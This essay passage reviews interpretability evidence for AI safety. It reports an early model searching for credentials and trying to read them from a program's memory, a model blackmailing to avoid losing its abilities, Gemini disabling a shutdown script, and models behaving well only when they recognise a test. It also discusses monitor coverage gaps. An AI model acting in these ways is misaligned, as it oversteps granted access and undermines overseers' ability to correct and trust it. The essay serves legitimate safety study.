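This is the best evidence that a single feature can be useful for safety without a circuit, much as a gene can be a good drug target before anyone knows its pathway. But the OpenAI team found this feature by trying many and keeping the few that worked, so it doesn't show what a typical feature does. The ten features had different effects. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas a feature for sarcasm could cause factual errors. None of the fine-tuned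 models had a pattern of misbehaviour that matched that of any single feature, and the team writes that circuit-level work may be needed to understand how the features interact.

They also had a fairly easy problem. They knew what misbehaviour they were looking for, another model could recognise it, and the fine-tuning was brief. The misalignment was also simple to remedy, since further fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code reduced it to 0.1%.

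Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments on four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. In Gemma 3 27B, adding one feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. This result was exceptional, as only 20% of the candidate features caused misalignment. They had selected around 30 candidates per model, mostly by reading the labels of features whose activity had changed a lot.

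The labels did help. For three of the models, Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 features chosen at random from those whose activity had changed most. The table gives the highest misalignment rate each feature produced, averaged over the features, with incoherent answers again limited to 10%.

| Model | Selected features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
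| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

The amount a feature's activity had changed did not correlate with how well it steered the model. A feature that was good at causing misalignment was not necessarily good at suppressing it. The strongest features in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently suppress misalignment in models fine-tuned on medical, legal and security advice.

An interaction could cause this asymmetry. If either of two features is enough to make a model malicious, adding one to an aligned model will do so, but removing one from a model that has both won't make it aligned. Vetter and colleagues suggest, more simply, that suppression works best when the feature matches whatever causes the misalignment in that model. They edited one feature at a time, so their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

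### A feature that also restrains

The Mythos Preview card describes a feature whose effect was harder to predict. A user asked an early version of the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials. When it reported this, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the file system for credentials and finally tried to extract them from a running program's memory. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points and peaked when the model proposed reading the program's memory.

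Suppressing this feature and amplifying it both reduced the search for credentials, although one might expect amplification to make the model more reckless. Anthropic tested this by repeatedly generating new continuations of the transcript. Suppression reduced the search because the idea no longer came up and the model carried on by ordinary means. Amplification reduced it strongly, often because the model's output described the task as unsafe and refused to continue.

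Astral Codex Ten says that blocking the features for security risks and unsafe code made the model "even more aggressive", but the card doesn't report this. The card's evidence that the feature restrains the model comes from amplifying it.

In some other settings, moderate amplification made misbehaviour more common and stronger amplification made it less common. Anthropic thinks that such features have two roles. They bring a forbidden action to mind, and they also carry a negative association that can trigger refusal. If p is the chance that the idea arises and r is the chance of refusal once it has, then

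rate of misbehaviour = p(1 − r)

With invented numbers, this gives:

| Feature | p | r | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| Normal | 0.6 | 0.1 | 54% |
| Moderately amplified | 0.8 | 0.2 | 64% |
| Strongly amplified | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9% |

The two roles interact because refusal matters only if the idea has arisen. A researcher who tested only a small increase in the feature would conclude that it promotes misbehaviour, which is wrong for a large increase. This is a serious problem for choosing edits from labels, though researchers can discover it by testing several strengths. The card gives detailed results for only one transcript, so it is unclear how many features behave this way.

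Anthropic also steered the model with emotion vectors, which are directions found by contrasting activations on stories about characters with different emotions. Vectors for peaceful and relaxed states made destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, more common, while vectors for frustration and paranoia made them less common. The relaxed model deliberated less before it acted, and deliberation usually made it more careful.

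Astral Codex Ten describes an earlier experiment in which a calm vector had a more reassuring effect. A Claude model faced the loss of its abilities and could blackmail the person responsible, and the calm vector made it more likely to accept the loss. The two experiments used different models, so the difference in results could come from the model or from the situation. In either case, it would be unsafe to assume that making a model calmer makes it behave better.

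An edit's effect can also change when training continues, so developers who rely on an edit need to test it again after each round of training. Anthropic tried to explain why some kinds of misbehaviour became more common after pretraining, but found that the causal effects of individual features often changed as training continued. Simple searches of the training data sometimes worked better, because they found examples in which very similar behaviour was rewarded.

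### Suppressing evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes an example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it was much better than earlier models at recognising them. When Anthropic subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness, its rate of misalignment rose to roughly 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better.

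The same approach had smaller effects on an early version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic inhibited three vectors, for recognising a test, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when unobserved. The model mentioned being in a test less often, and misbehaviour increased modestly. Most of the increase was in cooperation with human misuse, and a smaller part was in cooperation with harmful system prompts. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with the vectors inhibited, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without any steering.

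If the inhibition worked, these results are encouraging, because they suggest that the model behaves much the same whether or not it recognises a test. But the vectors may have captured only part of its evaluation awareness, or other components may have compensated for the suppressed part, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small. A small effect from suppressing one representation is therefore weak evidence that the representation does not matter. Researchers could look for compensation by applying conditional co-ablation to directions instead of heads.

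### Amodei's brain scan

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers struggle to rule out dangerous behaviour because they cannot see how their models work. Behavioural tests are especially unreliable for deception, since a deceptive model might pass them. Amodei compares this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. Evidence from inside the model could help even when the model's answers cannot be trusted.

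Amodei's long-run aim is a "brain scan" that is highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, and Amodei bet strongly on a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. One reason for optimism was an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model for other teams to find. Several succeeded, and some of them used interpretability productively.

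Interactions are a minor obstacle to much of this, because scanning for known problems is a form of detection. Incomplete coverage is probably a larger obstacle. Amodei reports that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he believes even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. He also expects developers to scan a model, treat it and scan it again, and the second scan could reveal unexpected effects of the treatment.

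But Amodei also hopes that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks. To do that, they would have to account for every possible input, including combinations nobody has tried. Even a complete list of features would not be enough, because developers would also need to know how the features interact.

### Complexity and edge cases

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that such an explanation is possible. They describe AI models as complex systems with countless weak, nonlinear connections, like the weather or the brain. The weights of a large model take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out nearly everything. If a short explanation were enough, they argue, the model could probably be much smaller. The omitted details are likely to include edge cases,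 which are often where the risks are.

They also point to the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The components they found did less well when the task's format changed slightly.

The point about edge cases is strong, and high scores for an explanation do not answer it. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse has a standard deviation of 1 across ordinary prompts. On one prompt in 10,000, an interaction lowers it by 5, enough to make the model comply with a dangerous request. This adds only about 5² / 10,000 = 0.0025 to the variance, so an additive explanation could account for 99.7% of the variance and miss every dangerous case. The small residuals that Ma and colleagues measured in late layers therefore suggest that the effects of typical edits can be predicted, but they do not provide assurance that a model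 is safe.

The argument is less convincing against explaining particular behaviours. Explaining how a model checks the colour of a banana doesn't require compressing the whole model, and Kamath and colleagues found that explanation by looking directly at the interactions. Complex systems can also have structure that makes them easier to study, as the yeast map shows.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start with high-level representations, such as honesty, and control those directly. This may well be more practical than tracing circuits, but it does not avoid the problem of interactions. The emotion vectors in the Mythos card are high-level representations, and their labels were a poor guide to their effects. The combined effect of several steering vectors can also be hard to predict. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that models often behave much the same after losing entire layers. They take this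 as a reason to study how the whole model is organised, but it also means that a direction may have substitutes.

### Judging tools by their use

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has largely given up its earlier goal of complete reverse engineering. Its reasons include the error in feature dictionaries and self-repair, which makes it hard to get clean information from causal experiments. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes choosing a concrete task that stands in for a real safety problem, trying the simplest methods first and keeping whatever works. Its main example is the Sonnet 4.5 case, because Anthropic found a useful edit with a "highly incomplete understanding" of the model.

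The simplest way to investigate a model's behaviour is sometimes to read its written reasoning and change its prompt, without examining its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Researchers read its reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

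The evidence on interactions weakens this view least, because the view does not depend on the parts adding up. Marks similarly argues that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. According to Rob Wiblin's introduction to a 2025 interview with Nanda, detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help if other techniques fill the gaps.

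How much a monitor helps depends on what it is used for. Suppose a dangerous plan involves three concepts, and a monitor catches each with an independent probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The monitor would be an excellent alarm, because it would catch at least one concept 99% of the time. But it would catch all three only 53% of the time, which makes it a poor tool for working out how they combine.

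The pragmatic approach works less well for assurance, because it needs a task on which researchers can measure success, and they can't score a tool on failures nobody has seen. The DeepMind team recognises a version of this problem, giving the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions. It would do well on a test made of such admissions but fail on strategic deception.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which defends the goal of fully understanding networks, replies that mechanistic understanding can make it much easier to find out what is going on. It cites progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits, including the work on weight-sparse models. This is a reasonable bet for assurance, since knowing the mechanism can let researchers predict mistakes on inputs nobody has tried, as it did for nested lists. But researchers have done this only for small circuits,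 where they could deal with the relevant interactions.

Developers currently must judge risk without such an explanation. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic rates the overall risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models". That judgement draws on behavioural tests and monitoring as well as interpretability. Anthropic's separate risk report on the model discloses errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security. Anthropic does not believe these errors pose significant risks at the model's level of ability, but says the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.
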